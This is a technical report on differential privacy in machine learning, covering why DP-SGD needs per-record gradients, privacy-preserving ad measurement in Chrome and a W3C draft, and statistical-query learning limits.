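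The main objection is that personal information can be on the web without its subjects having agreed to its use in training. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raised this concern in a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, and McKenna and colleagues also note that companies often collect web data without explicit consent. The VaultGemma Team add that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised, and that anyone can search an openly released model for it. They warn that calling such a model private creates "a false sense of security".

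A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' notes with differential privacy can limit what the resulting model reveals about those notes, whatever the model learned earlier. Sinha's talk describes the aim as preventing the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset. The dispute is therefore mostly about whose data a privacy claim covers. A trainer can settle it by naming the dataset and the privacy unit along with ε and δ, and by saying that the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

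## Why does DP-SGD need records or their gradients?

The losses described so far apply to a trainer who has access to the records. An analyst who receives only noisy tables cannot run DP-SGD at all. Diemert and colleagues stated this in 2022 without proof. For logistic regression, the proof takes a few lines and shows which part of the gradient is missing from the tables.

### What each step has to reach

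| Step | What it uses | Can an analyst with no access to the records do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a batch | Records that the trainer can pick out one by one, in secret | No |
| Compute gradients | Each record's features and label, and the current parameters | No |
| Clip | Each record's own gradient, before the sum | No |
| Add noise | The exact sum | No |
| Update the model | The noisy sum | Yes |

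The update is the only step in DP-SGD that works on gradients already protected by noise. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, replace the standard update with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. An outside analyst could use any optimiser if given the noisy gradients.

To sample records at random, a program must be able to fetch any record. *Scalable DP-SGD* notes that Opacus, a software library for private training, supports Poisson sampling but works well only with fast random access, for instance when the whole dataset fits in memory. A table of aggregates contains only totals over everyone, so an analyst can't draw a random batch of records from it.

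Full-data training and DP-FTRL both work without sampling. But DP-FTRL still uses the true gradient at every step, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain.

DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before summing, because one record could otherwise reverse the direction of the total. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) notes that ordinary training often clips too, but that clipping the average is usually enough there. Clipping the total to length C also limits its sensitivity, to 2C according to *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on hardware for private training, but it leaves much less signal. With a batch of 1,000, the sum of individually clipped gradients can be 1,000C long, with noise scaled to C. A clipped total is at most C long, with noise scaled to 2C, so its best possible signal-to-noise ratio is 2,000 times worse.

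Some models need no clipping because the length of each record's gradient is already bounded. In logistic regression on categorical features, a record's gradient is a list of zeros and ones multiplied by the prediction error, which is at most 1. Each record in the 2021 advertising competition had 190 ones, one per table, so its gradient could be no longer than √190, or about 13.8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the 2013 version of DP-SGD, for linear classifiers, relied on such a bound.

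A logistic model can therefore do without sampling and without clipping. It still needs a gradient computed at the current parameters in every step.

### The gradient as two sums

For a record with features x, label y and predicted probability p, this gradient is (p − y)·x. Reversing the sign and adding up over all records gives the gradient of the log-likelihood, which Diemert and colleagues write as a difference of two sums:

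Σ y·x − Σ p·x.

Each entry of the label sum, Σ y·x, is the number of clicks among the records with a given value. These counts form the label column of the tables and stay the same throughout training. Each entry of the prediction sum, Σ p·x, is the sum of the model's predictions for the same records. It involves no labels, but it changes with the parameters. It also depends on which features occur together, because p depends on a record's whole score.

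In the toy dataset of five ad displays, the first step needs only the one-feature tables. All four parameters start at zero, so every prediction is 0.5 and each prediction sum is half the corresponding count.

| | w0 | Value 2 | Value B | Value a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Label sum | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction sum | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

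With a step size of 1, the parameters become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), and the predictions differ from record to record. Of the three records with B, the one that also has 1 and b gets a prediction of 0.73, while the one that also has 2 and a gets 0.95. The one-feature tables show that B occurs three times but not which other values occur with it, so they aren't enough to compute the second step.

### Two datasets with the same one-feature tables

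Consider two datasets of four records, where each record has two binary features and a binary label. Dataset A contains the points (0,0) and (1,1), each once with label 0 and once with label 1. Dataset B contains the points (0,1) and (1,0), also once with each label.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Records in A | Label sum in A | Records in B | Label sum in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
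| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both datasets, each value of each feature occurs in two records with a label sum of 1. The one-feature tables are therefore identical.

A logistic model without w0 whose two parameters both equal 1 has different gradients on A and B. For feature 1, the label sum is 1 in both datasets. In A, the two records where feature 1 equals 1 are at (1,1), with a score of 2 and a prediction of 0.881, so the gradient entry is 1 − 2 × 0.881 = −0.76. In B, they are at (1,0), with a score of 1 and a prediction of 0.731, so the entry is 1 − 2 × 0.731 = −0.46. Feature 2 has the same entries as feature 1. A procedure that uses only the one-feature tables must return the same answer for A and B, so it gets the gradient wrong for at least one of them.

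The trained models can also differ, though not in this example, where setting both parameters to zero is optimal for both datasets. Suppose instead that each point has four records, three of them with label 1. The one-feature tables still match. On A, any two parameters that add up to 1.10 are optimal, while on B both must equal 1.10. For a new record at (1,1), the model trained on A predicts label 1 with probability 0.75, and the model trained on B predicts it with probability 0.90.

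The two-feature table distinguishes A from B through the pair difference, which is 4 for A and −4 for B. The other numbers that the weighted Fourier method measures are the same for both. *ResidualPlanner+* (2023), which describes a related method for releasing tables, proves that the part of a table specific to a combination of features is orthogonal to the tables that do not include that combination. An analyst therefore can't build an unbiased estimate of the pair difference from one-feature tables, however many records they cover.

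### The same gap one order higher

With three features, two-feature tables no longer determine the gradient. Suppose one dataset contains the four points with an even number of ones and another contains the four points with an odd number, with each point again appearing once with each label. Both datasets have the same two-feature tables, with two records and a label sum of 1 in every row. But when all three parameters equal 1, each gradient entry is −1.52 for the even dataset and −1.37 for the odd one.

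The construction works for any number of features, but the gap narrows as the number grows. The next table gives the average prediction among records where feature 1 equals 1, with all parameters equal to 1.

| Features | Largest tables that match | Even dataset | Odd dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One feature | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 3 | Two features | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.039 |
| 4 | Three features | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.009 |

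Here each extra order cuts the gap to about a quarter, but when all parameters equal 3, it cuts the gap only in half. Pairwise tables can therefore come close to the right gradient when the parameters are moderate, but they aren't guaranteed to.

An analyst can compute a sum over records from a small table if the function being summed depends on only a few features, and He et al. rely on this. At fixed parameters the prediction sum is also a sum over records, but p depends on every feature in the model, so no fixed set of small tables is enough. Only a table over all the features always suffices, and 19 features with ten values each have 10^19 combinations.

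Neural networks, the main use of DP-SGD, are harder still. Their last layer is often a logistic regression on inputs that the earlier layers compute from the features. These inputs change whenever those layers' parameters do, so even the label sum is no longer fixed.

### Squared loss needs only fixed totals

The obstacle comes from the model and its loss function. Suppose a linear model predicts the score s = θ·x itself, where θ is the list of parameters, and the loss is half the squared error. With the sign reversed as before, the gradient is

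Σ y·x − (Σ x·xᵀ)·θ.

The parameters now stand outside the sum. The matrix Σ x·xᵀ counts, for each pair of values, the records that have both, and it never changes. From these counts and the label sums, the analyst can compute the gradient at any θ. The totals are sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain all the information from the data needed to train this model. Ferrando and Sheldon (2024), in *Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation*, prove that two-feature tables supply all of these statistics when the label is included as a feature. The proof also covers numerical features, such as years of education, as long as each takes a limited number of values.

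In the examples above, with all parameters equal to 1, each entry of the squared-loss gradient is −3 for A and −1 for B, so computing the gradient of a linear model also requires the two-feature table. Each entry is −6 for both the even and odd datasets, and three-feature tables would add nothing to the calculation.

Log loss has no such finite list of totals. For scores between −π and π, the predicted probability equals the infinite series

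p = 1/2 + s/4 − s³/48 + s⁵/480 − …

Multiplying by x and summing turns the first two terms into counts of single values and pairs. The cubic term requires counts of combinations of up to four features, the next term up to six, and so on. Ferrando and Sheldon replace the log loss with a quadratic approximation, which is one of several ways to estimate the prediction sum. Squared loss avoids the approximation, but a model trained with it can predict values below 0 or above 1, which is awkward for an advertiser who bids according to the probability of a click.

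### Adding the noise only once

DP-SGD goes back to the records at every step. Older methods add noise only once, so they might seem to suit an analyst without records better. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, analyse two of them. Both start from the function

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(θ, record) + (Λ/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where Λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The features of each record have a length of at most 1, and the loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most 1 with the score.

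Output perturbation finds the θ that minimises J and adds a noise vector b to it. Replacing one record changes the gradient of J by at most 2/n, and the penalty gives J a curvature of at least Λ, so the minimising θ moves by at most 2/(nΛ). Drawing b with density proportional to e^(−nΛε‖b‖/2) gives pure differential privacy.

Objective perturbation adds a random linear term, b·θ/n, to J and releases the exact minimum of the result. Here the density of b is proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), with

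ε′ = ε − 2·ln(1 + c/(nΛ)),

where c is the largest curvature of the loss, 1/4 for log loss. (If ε′ is not positive, the method strengthens the penalty.) The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the dataset and the released parameters together determine b. Replacing one record changes this b by at most 2 in length, which changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε′. The small deduction from ε covers the remaining effect, a change in how densely the possible outputs are packed.

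With 50,000 records, 100 parameters, Λ = 0.001 and ε = 1, one record can move the minimum by 0.04, and output perturbation adds noise with an average length of 4. The random term in objective perturbation moves the minimum by at most 4.04 on average, and by less in any direction where the data add curvature to J. Output perturbation always adds enough noise for the case where J has the least curvature. This helps explain why objective perturbation was generally more accurate in the experiments of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

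But both methods have to minimise a sum over the records, and Chaudhuri and colleagues state that their algorithm has access to the entire dataset. The proof for objective perturbation also requires the exact minimum, which real programs don't reach. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, build on an earlier remedy that accepts an approximate minimum and adds noise a second time. They find the method competitive with DP-SGD on linear models when the privacy loss from tuning DP-SGD counts towards its privacy budget.

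Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, remove the second dose of noise for certain smooth convex losses, including log loss with a penalty. Their method draws a noise vector z once and then repeats

θ_new = θ − η · (∇J(θ) + z),

where ∇J(θ) is the gradient of J over all the records at the current θ. The number of steps that their proof requires grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible curvature of J. In the example above this ratio is about 250, and the requirement comes to about 500 steps times a logarithmic factor. Each step reads all 50,000 records.

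| Method | Where the noise goes | What the holder of the records computes |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | The finished parameters | The minimum of J |
| Objective perturbation | The function J | The minimum of the altered J |
| DP-SGD | Each sum of gradients | Clipped gradients at every step |
| Noisy tables | The counts and label sums | The tables, once, for any model |

Only the tables let the analyst choose a model after the holder has finished. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, output and objective perturbation also require a convex function with a single minimum, which rules out most neural networks.

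### Missing information, not missing privacy

An analyst with noisy tables does not need DP-SGD for privacy, because any training on the tables is post-processing. Running DP-SGD on artificial records made from the tables would add noise for no benefit.

The noise in the label column acts like objective perturbation. If the analyst replaces the exact label sum with Σ y·x + z, the log-likelihood gains the term z·θ, a random linear function of the parameters. The analyst still lacks the prediction sum, which depends only on the features.

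Less noise would not give DP-SGD the records or gradients it needs, since even the exact tables for datasets A and B did not contain them. In the competition data, Diemert and colleagues found that removing the noise raised normalised cross-entropy by less than 0.001 for the winning method, which estimated the prediction sum from unlabelled records. They concluded that aggregation was the main difficulty, not noise.

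Privacy still limits how much of the missing information a holder can release. Adding all 969 three-feature tables to the competition's 190 tables would raise the standard deviation of the noise needed in every count from 17 to 42. Adding one table over all 19 features instead would barely change the noise, but most of its non-empty rows would probably contain too few displays to stand out from it.

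## What do existing systems that release only noisy totals allow?

Two systems for measuring online ads release only noisy totals. One is a pair of Chrome interfaces that Google has decided to retire, and the other is a draft standard for all browsers. Both let advertisers count the purchases that follow an ad, but neither lets them send a model to the browser and get a gradient back.

### Chrome's summary reports

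The site that shows an ad and the shop that makes the sale each have only half of a record. Advertisers have traditionally joined the halves with third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same person on different sites. Chrome's Attribution Reporting interface joins them inside the browser instead. A second interface, Private Aggregation, produces the same kind of report for other totals, such as the number of people who saw an ad.

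*On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blog that shows ads for shoes. When an ad appears, the advertising company registers it with the browser, along with an expiry date and the first part of a key, such as the campaign's name. If the person who saw the ad buys shoes before that date, the shop's page supplies the rest of the key and a value, such as the price. The browser matches the purchase to the most recent ad and sends the company a report containing the encrypted key and value.

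Only an aggregation service can decrypt these reports, and it runs on isolated hardware designed to keep the data from everyone else. The company submits a batch of reports and a list of keys. For each key, the service returns the sum of the values plus discrete Laplace noise, which takes only whole-number values.

The values are whole numbers too, and the values credited to one ad can total at most 65,536. The noise has a scale of 65,536/ε. A company that wants only one count can report every purchase as 65,536 and divide the total by 65,536, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 1. Several counts must share the limit. In the 2021 advertising competition, each record could change 570 numbers. Under Chrome's rules, the noise in each number would have a standard deviation of about 81 at ε = 10, compared with 17 for the competition's Gaussian noise.

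The service allowed an ε of up to 64 for each report. At that setting, the standard deviation of the noise is only about 2% of the most one ad can contribute, so the noise would hardly hide a contribution of that size. Each report could count towards only one request. Google had proposed letting companies add up the same reports again in different ways, but the service did not support this.

Ghazi and colleagues prove that both interfaces satisfy differential privacy under certain assumptions, even if companies choose their requests and people change their behaviour in response to earlier results. The proof does not cover a possible leak from missing reports. In some configurations the browser sends no report when a purchase matches no ad, so a missing report can reveal that the person had not seen a matching ad. Chrome sent occasional fake reports to obscure this, but they provide no formal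 guarantee.

### Noisy labels for individual ads

Chrome's interfaces hid less than the 2022 proposal that Diemert and colleagues studied, which treated both features and labels as sensitive. Ghazi and colleagues assume that the company already knows what happens on each site and that only the link between sites needs protection. The company can therefore keep its own log of ads and their features. For logistic regression, it can compute the prediction sum from this log and get the label sum from a summary report, so it doesn't need to request gradients.

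Attribution Reporting also offered event-level reports, which gave a noisy, simplified record of the purchases that followed each ad. A company could add these reports to its own log as labels and train an ordinary model on the result. This record-level training with noisy labels needed neither DP-SGD nor contingency tables.

### Google's decision to retire the interfaces

Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire ten of its advertising and privacy technologies, including both interfaces, citing low adoption and industry feedback about their expected value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). In February 2025, Attribution Reporting was active on about 22% of page loads in Chrome and Private Aggregation on 3.5%, according to Ghazi and colleagues. Chrome had also decided to keep letting users choose whether to allow third-party cookies, so advertisers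 could still link many ads to purchases without noise.

Google said it would phase out the interfaces through Chrome's and Android's usual processes. Chavez supports a shared web standard for measuring ads in the future.

### The draft web standard

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Attribution Level 1* is a working draft of that standard, dated 10 September 2026. Its editors work for Google, Meta and Mozilla. The draft has no equivalent of Chrome's event-level reports.

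A site that shows an ad asks the browser to save it with a bucket number. The buckets form a histogram, a contingency table of purchases for one chosen grouping, such as the ad's design. After a purchase, the shop requests a report and specifies the number of buckets, the purchase's value, the maximum value for any report, and ε. The browser looks for matching ads and adds the value to the bucket of the most recent one, unless the sites have set other priorities or the shop wants to split the credit. It then encrypts the whole histogram. If no ad matches or the privacy budget has run out, every bucket contains zero, and the shop can't distinguish this report from any other.

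Two separate organisations add up the reports, using a protocol based on Prio. The browser splits each number into two random-looking shares and encrypts one for each organisation's server. For example, suppose all sums wrap round at 100. One browser splits the value 3 into 71 and 32, and another splits the value 1 into 58 and 43. The first server adds 71 and 58 to get 29, and the second adds 32 and 43 to get 75. These add up to 104, which wraps round to the correct total of 4, although neither server received either browser's original value.

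Individual reports stay secret as long as at least one of the two servers is honest, but either server can corrupt the total. Each report includes a cryptographic proof that its values sum to no more than a set limit. The proof can only enforce limits that are powers of two, so a dishonest browser can sometimes contribute almost double the allowed maximum. The servers require at least 20 reports to compute a total, reject any report they have already used, and add noise to the result.

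| | Chrome's summary reports | Attribution Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds up the reports | One service on isolated hardware | Two independent servers |
| What a report contributes | A whole number for a key | Whole numbers in preset buckets |
| Uses of each report | One | One |
| Limit on ε | 64 per report | Set by the browser maker, per site and week |
| Noisy labels for individual ads | Yes, in separate reports | No |

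### What the privacy budget covers

The privacy unit in the draft is the combination of one browser profile, one shop's site and one week of ads. A person who uses a phone and a laptop therefore has two separate budgets with every shop, and gets new ones each week.

The browser reduces the budget only by what its own data contributes, an approach called individual differential privacy. With the default search period, which spans several weeks, each week that contains a matching ad is charged

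ε · (value of the purchase)/(highest value allowed).

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a $60 purchase, a maximum value of 100 and ε = 0.5. The privacy loss is 0.3 for each week with a matching ad and zero for the other weeks.

The guarantee for each site depends on two assumptions, and the W3C draft says that "neither assumption can hold in practice". One is that the data a site can query does not depend on results that other sites received earlier. This fails when a shop learns which ads work, improves its own, and wins customers from a competitor. The competitor's data then depends on the first shop's results, which the competitor's budget doesn't account for.

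The other assumption is that one site's requests never affect another site's reports. Browsers need limits that all sites share, because a company with many sites could otherwise combine their budgets. If one site's requests use up a shared limit, other sites start receiving zeros, from which they can learn something about the person's activity elsewhere. This information is noisy and covers many people, but no site's budget accounts for it.

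The draft responds with a global budget that limits what all sites together can learn from one browser in a week. Its guarantee needs neither assumption, but the budget has to be many times larger than the budget for one site, or ordinary browsing would exhaust it. If each site had ε = 1 and the global budget were 50 times as large, the global guarantee would be ε = 50, which is almost meaningless. The draft therefore treats the global budget as a fallback against coordinated attacks and relies mainly on the per-site budgets, whose formal guarantee is incomplete.

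Domain names are cheap, so an attacker could also use many sites to use up a shared budget and leave competitors with empty reports. Tholoniat and colleagues propose quotas that limit how much of the budget each site can use. In tests on advertising data from Criteo, the quotas protected ordinary sites during such an attack. The W3C draft includes a quota for each site that shows ads.

### Who benefits from the standard

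Some criticism of the standard is about economics rather than privacy. Toohey (2026), in *When Meta, Google, and Apple agree on "privacy," watch your wallet*, reports that the blogger Don Marti thinks the standard favours search engines, social networks and app stores. Their ads often reach people who are already about to buy, so these platforms can take credit for sales that ads on smaller sites produced. Marti wants the W3C to abandon the standard.

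The W3C draft accepts part of this argument, warning that simple rules for assigning credit can be biased and that some people would have bought the product without seeing an ad. It recommends randomised trials, but browsers don't yet offer a way to keep a person in the same trial group across sites. Marti's objection applies to any system that credits the last ad, including one based on cookies.

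The draft justifies the standard by arguing that better measurement helps advertisers avoid waste and websites earn more from the ads that pay for free content. It acknowledges that the benefit to users is indirect. It also argues that as many people as possible should take part, because the total grows with participation while the noise stays the same size. Users must be able to turn the feature off, and sites can't detect that they have done so.

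### Why gradient requests do not fit

The draft standard offers no way to compute a gradient. One site chooses the bucket when the ad appears, and the shop chooses the value later without knowing which ad will match. The browser only adds the value to the bucket and cannot run a model. People who never visit the shop send no report, although their records also belong in the gradient.

If browsers could compute gradients, they would have to express signed fractions as non-negative whole numbers. A browser could, for example, multiply each entry by 100, round it, and use separate buckets for positive and negative entries. The gradient of record 1 in the toy dataset, (−0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5), would become 50 in three of the negative buckets.

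The contribution limit would be a bigger problem because it applies to the sum of the entries rather than their L2 length. In a model with a million parameters, a gradient of length C can have entries whose absolute values add up to 1,000C. Laplace noise for that sum has a standard deviation of about 1,400C per entry at ε = 1. For the same ε, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of only 3.7C at δ = 10^(−5).

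Training also needs many steps, and each report can be used only once. After each update, the trainer would need new reports computed with the new parameters, and people would have to visit the shop again to produce them. In the 2016 DP-SGD example, each record took part in about 100 steps, with a total ε of about 1. The browser adds up the ε of each contribution, so a privacy accountant or random sampling wouldn't lower the total. To contribute 100 times within a weekly budget of ε = 1, a person could use only ε = 0.01 each time. The noise would have a standard deviation of 283 times the largest allowed contribution, compared with 4 times in the 2016 run. Once the budget ran out, the browser would send zeros, and the trainer wouldn't know that part of the gradient was missing.

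A few fixed tables fit the interface much better. Each ad belongs to only one bucket, so if there are more tables, the site has to save the ad again for each extra one, and the shop has to request a separate report for each table. The next table shows the noise for someone who makes one purchase under a budget of ε = 1, when every purchase counts as 1.

| Tables of purchases | ε for each table | Standard deviation of the noise per count |
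|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 19, one per feature | 0.053 | 54 |
| 190, including all pairs of features | 0.0053 | 537 |

With Gaussian noise, 190 tables would need a standard deviation of only about 51 at δ = 10^(−5), but the draft's budget rules are designed for Laplace noise. When a company trains one model for many advertisers, each advertiser's totals carry their own noise, so adding up the totals of 100 advertisers makes the standard deviation ten times as large. According to Tholoniat and colleagues, the W3C group plans to support requests that cover several advertisers, partly for training models that choose ads.

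### Official statistics without noise

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued an order against added noise, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which applies to new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The department says its main aim is to give the public accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau says noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, but accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, Dwork (2026) predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, and gives an example in which grouped totals fail to keep the sizes of individual breweries confidential. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the Census Bureau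 chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because, of the methods that prevented reconstruction of individual records, it preserved the most useful data. BEA had been ready to adopt noise, but now groups and rounds its figures and says this lets it publish more data. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for delaying the one-year results of the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled for 29 October. The Census Bureau plans to bring that survey fully into line with the order by 2029.

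## How much can be learned in principle from noisy answers to aggregate queries?

The systems described so far release fixed tables. A data holder could also let analysts choose which totals to request, one after another. Learning theorists have studied this kind of access since the 1990s.

### Statistical queries

A statistical query is a request for the average of a bounded function over all records. The analyst supplies the function and a tolerance τ, and the answer can be any number within τ of the true average. In the toy dataset of five ad displays, the share of displays that have the value B and led to a click is 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.1, any answer from 0.3 to 0.5 is valid. Dividing any entry of a contingency table by the number of records answers such a query.

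Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, used this model to find learning methods that still work when some labels are wrong. His version takes the average over the population the records come from, so the tolerance must also cover sampling error. Kearns found that statistical queries were enough to learn almost every kind of pattern then known to be efficiently learnable from records.

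*Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005) turned the idea into a privacy mechanism in which a trusted administrator answers each query with a noisy sum. The noise can be much smaller than the sampling error if there are far fewer queries than rows. The paper showed that a few such queries are enough for k-means clustering, a decision-tree method and the perceptron (an early linear classifier), among others.

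In the local model, a statistical query can be answered by having each person evaluate the query's function on their own record and add Laplace noise, then averaging the messages. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, proved that statistical queries can also simulate the local model, so the same things can be learned with either. To simulate one person's message, their method draws a message as if from a blank record, uses a query to estimate how likely that message is across the population, and keeps or redraws it based on the estimate. Local privacy keeps the message's probability under the blank record within a factor of e^ε of its probability across the population, so few redraws are necessary.

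The equivalence does not account for the extra data that the local model needs. For a tolerance of 0.001 at ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, a local collector needs about 100 million people per query, while a trusted holder needs about a million. The equivalence also has an exception. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that local protocols that can query the same people repeatedly sometimes need exponentially less data than those that query each person only once.

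### Gradient descent by adaptive queries

Gradient descent fits this model well. At fixed parameters θ, if each record's gradient is clipped to length C, any one entry of it is a number between −C and C that depends only on that record. The average of that entry over all records is therefore a statistical query. The analyst queries every entry, updates θ and repeats at the new θ, so the queries are adaptive: later ones depend on earlier answers. The analyst never sees a record or any single record's gradient.

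Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015) prove in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* that noisy answers to aggregate queries are enough to solve several common types of convex problem. Their query-based methods need about as much data as known methods that use the records directly.

The privacy cost is easy to calculate under zCDP. If the holder adds noise with standard deviation s to each entry of the summed gradients, a step costs ρ = C²/(2s²). For 100 steps and a total budget of ρ = 0.5,

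100 · C²/(2s²) = 0.5, so s = 10C.

After averaging over a million records, the noise in each entry is only 10^(−5) · C. This budget corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10^(−5).

With T steps, p parameters and n records, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about (C/n) · √(pT/(2ρ)). The table uses a million records and ρ = 0.5.

| Steps | Noise per entry of the sum | Noise per entry of the average | Noise length, 100 parameters | Noise length, 1 million parameters |
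|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10C | 0.00001C | 0.0001C | 0.01C |
| 10,000 | 100C | 0.0001C | 0.001C | 0.1C |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000C | 0.001C | 0.01C | C |

The average gradient is never longer than C, and it usually shrinks during training. A small model can therefore be trained for many thousands of steps, but a model with a million parameters needs fewer steps or more records.

These figures assume that the holder treats the entries as one clipped vector. If the interface accepted only separate queries, each with a range from −C to C, the holder would have to assume that one record could move every entry by C. With a million parameters, the noise would be 1,000 times as large. Feldman and colleagues find a similar loss in theory, where querying each entry separately multiplies the required data by the number of parameters. One of their solutions is to rotate the vector at random first, which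 spreads its length over all the entries so that each query can have a much narrower range.

### Parity, which queries cannot find

Some patterns are easy to learn from individual records but almost impossible to detect with statistical queries. Suppose each record has 100 random binary features and a label that is 1 when an odd number of the features in a secret subset equal 1 (a parity function). Each record gives one equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which features belong to the subset. Slightly more than 100 records are usually enough to identify the subset.

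Kearns proved that no small number of statistical queries can do the same. The true answer to any one query hardly depends on the secret subset. In this example, its variance over all possible subsets is at most 2^(−102). With a tolerance of 10^(−5), the holder can therefore give the same answer for all but about 2 in 10^21 of the subsets, so each query rules out almost none of them.

The argument depends on the answers being inexact. For any group of records, the sum of the labels is even if and only if the counts for the features in the subset add up to an even number. Exact totals for one group therefore give one equation about the subset, and about 100 separate groups would reveal it. Noise of a few units prevents this by hiding whether a total is odd or even.

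Parity can be learned under differential privacy. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give a private method for a trusted party who holds the records, and the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of features. The method solves the equations given by a random sample of records and sometimes refuses to answer. Someone who collects only randomised messages can't do this, even if a trusted party shuffles the messages to hide who sent them. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) proves that, with D features and k messages per person, the number of people needed to learn parity grows at least as fast as 2^(D/(k+1)). For 100 features and one message each, that is about 10^15 people, ignoring constant factors.

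The gap between learning from individual records and learning from statistical queries remains even when some labels are wrong. *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives an efficient method for learning parities of a small set of features from records with some wrong labels, which statistical queries provably can't do efficiently. Parity is an extreme case, though, and few real outcomes depend on whether a count is odd or even.

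### Queries fixed in advance

An analyst who receives tables can't ask follow-up questions. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a problem, masked parity, in which being able to ask them exponentially reduces the number of queries needed. Half of the records each name one feature, and the label shows whether that feature is in a secret subset. In the other half, the label is the parity of the record's values for the features in that subset, but all of these labels may be flipped. With 100 features, an adaptive analyst finds the subset with 100 queries and uses one more to check for the flip. The last query depends on the subset, so the analyst can't write it before seeing the earlier answers. An analyst who must choose every query in advance can't reliably predict much more than three quarters of the labels without exponentially many queries.

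Masked parity is artificial, so later researchers looked for the same effect in ordinary problems. Smith, Thakurta and colleagues (2017) studied convex losses in the local model in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning*. The number of queries their one-round methods need grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They proved that this growth is unavoidable for one-round methods that use only information about the loss near chosen points.

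*Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (Daniely and Feldman, 2018) removed that restriction for two standard types of classifier: linear separators, which add up weighted features and check whether the total exceeds a threshold, and decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. In the local model, the number of people needed to learn either type grows exponentially with a power of the number of features when the queries are fixed, but only polynomially with the number of features when they are adaptive.

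The proof splits each query into a part that does not depend on the label and a part that is multiplied by it. If the second part is almost uncorrelated with the true labels, the data holder can leave it out and stay within the tolerance. A classifier and its opposite then produce the same answers. To avoid this, for every classifier and every distribution of features, at least one of the fixed queries must correlate with the labels. For linear separators, this requires exponentially many queries.

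*Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019) extends the result to separators with a large margin (a wide gap between the two classes) and to convex losses in general. It also notes easier cases, including least squares and logistic regression.

The requirement for exponentially many people in these results applies to the local model, not to tables with central noise. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that a trusted holder of the records can privately learn anything that is learnable from a moderate number of records, although the computation may take exponential time. But Daniely and Feldman also state their result for statistical queries, regardless of who adds the noise, so a moderate number of moderately accurate table entries is not enough to learn every linear separator on every distribution of features.

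That is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that tables fail on any particular advertising dataset. It also doesn't rule out success with two rounds of queries, and it assumes that the analyst doesn't know how the features are distributed. Daniely and Feldman show that fixed queries are enough to learn large-margin separators if the analyst does know the distribution. The gradient of their loss has one part that contains the labels but never changes and another that changes but needs no labels, like the label sum and prediction sum in logistic regression.

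### Why a data holder has to stop answering

Adaptive queries are useful, but Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 why a data holder can't keep answering them indefinitely. They considered a database with one secret bit per person, where each query counts the people in a chosen group whose bit is 1.

Suppose the answer for every possible group is within E of the true count. An attacker looks for any list of bits whose counts are also within E of every answer. One group consists of the people who have a 0 in reality but a 1 on the attacker's list. Its true count is 0, and its count on the list equals its size. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit holds for people with the opposite mistake, so the attacker's list is wrong for at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker recovers at least 960 bits.

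This attack uses 2^1,000 queries, but Dinur and Nissim also gave one that needs only a polynomial number. It works when the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of people. For a million people, √n is 1,000. Under zCDP with ρ = 0.5, a million separate counts also require noise with a standard deviation of 1,000. The gradient queries above can return a million entries with much less noise because clipping limits each record's combined effect on all of them.

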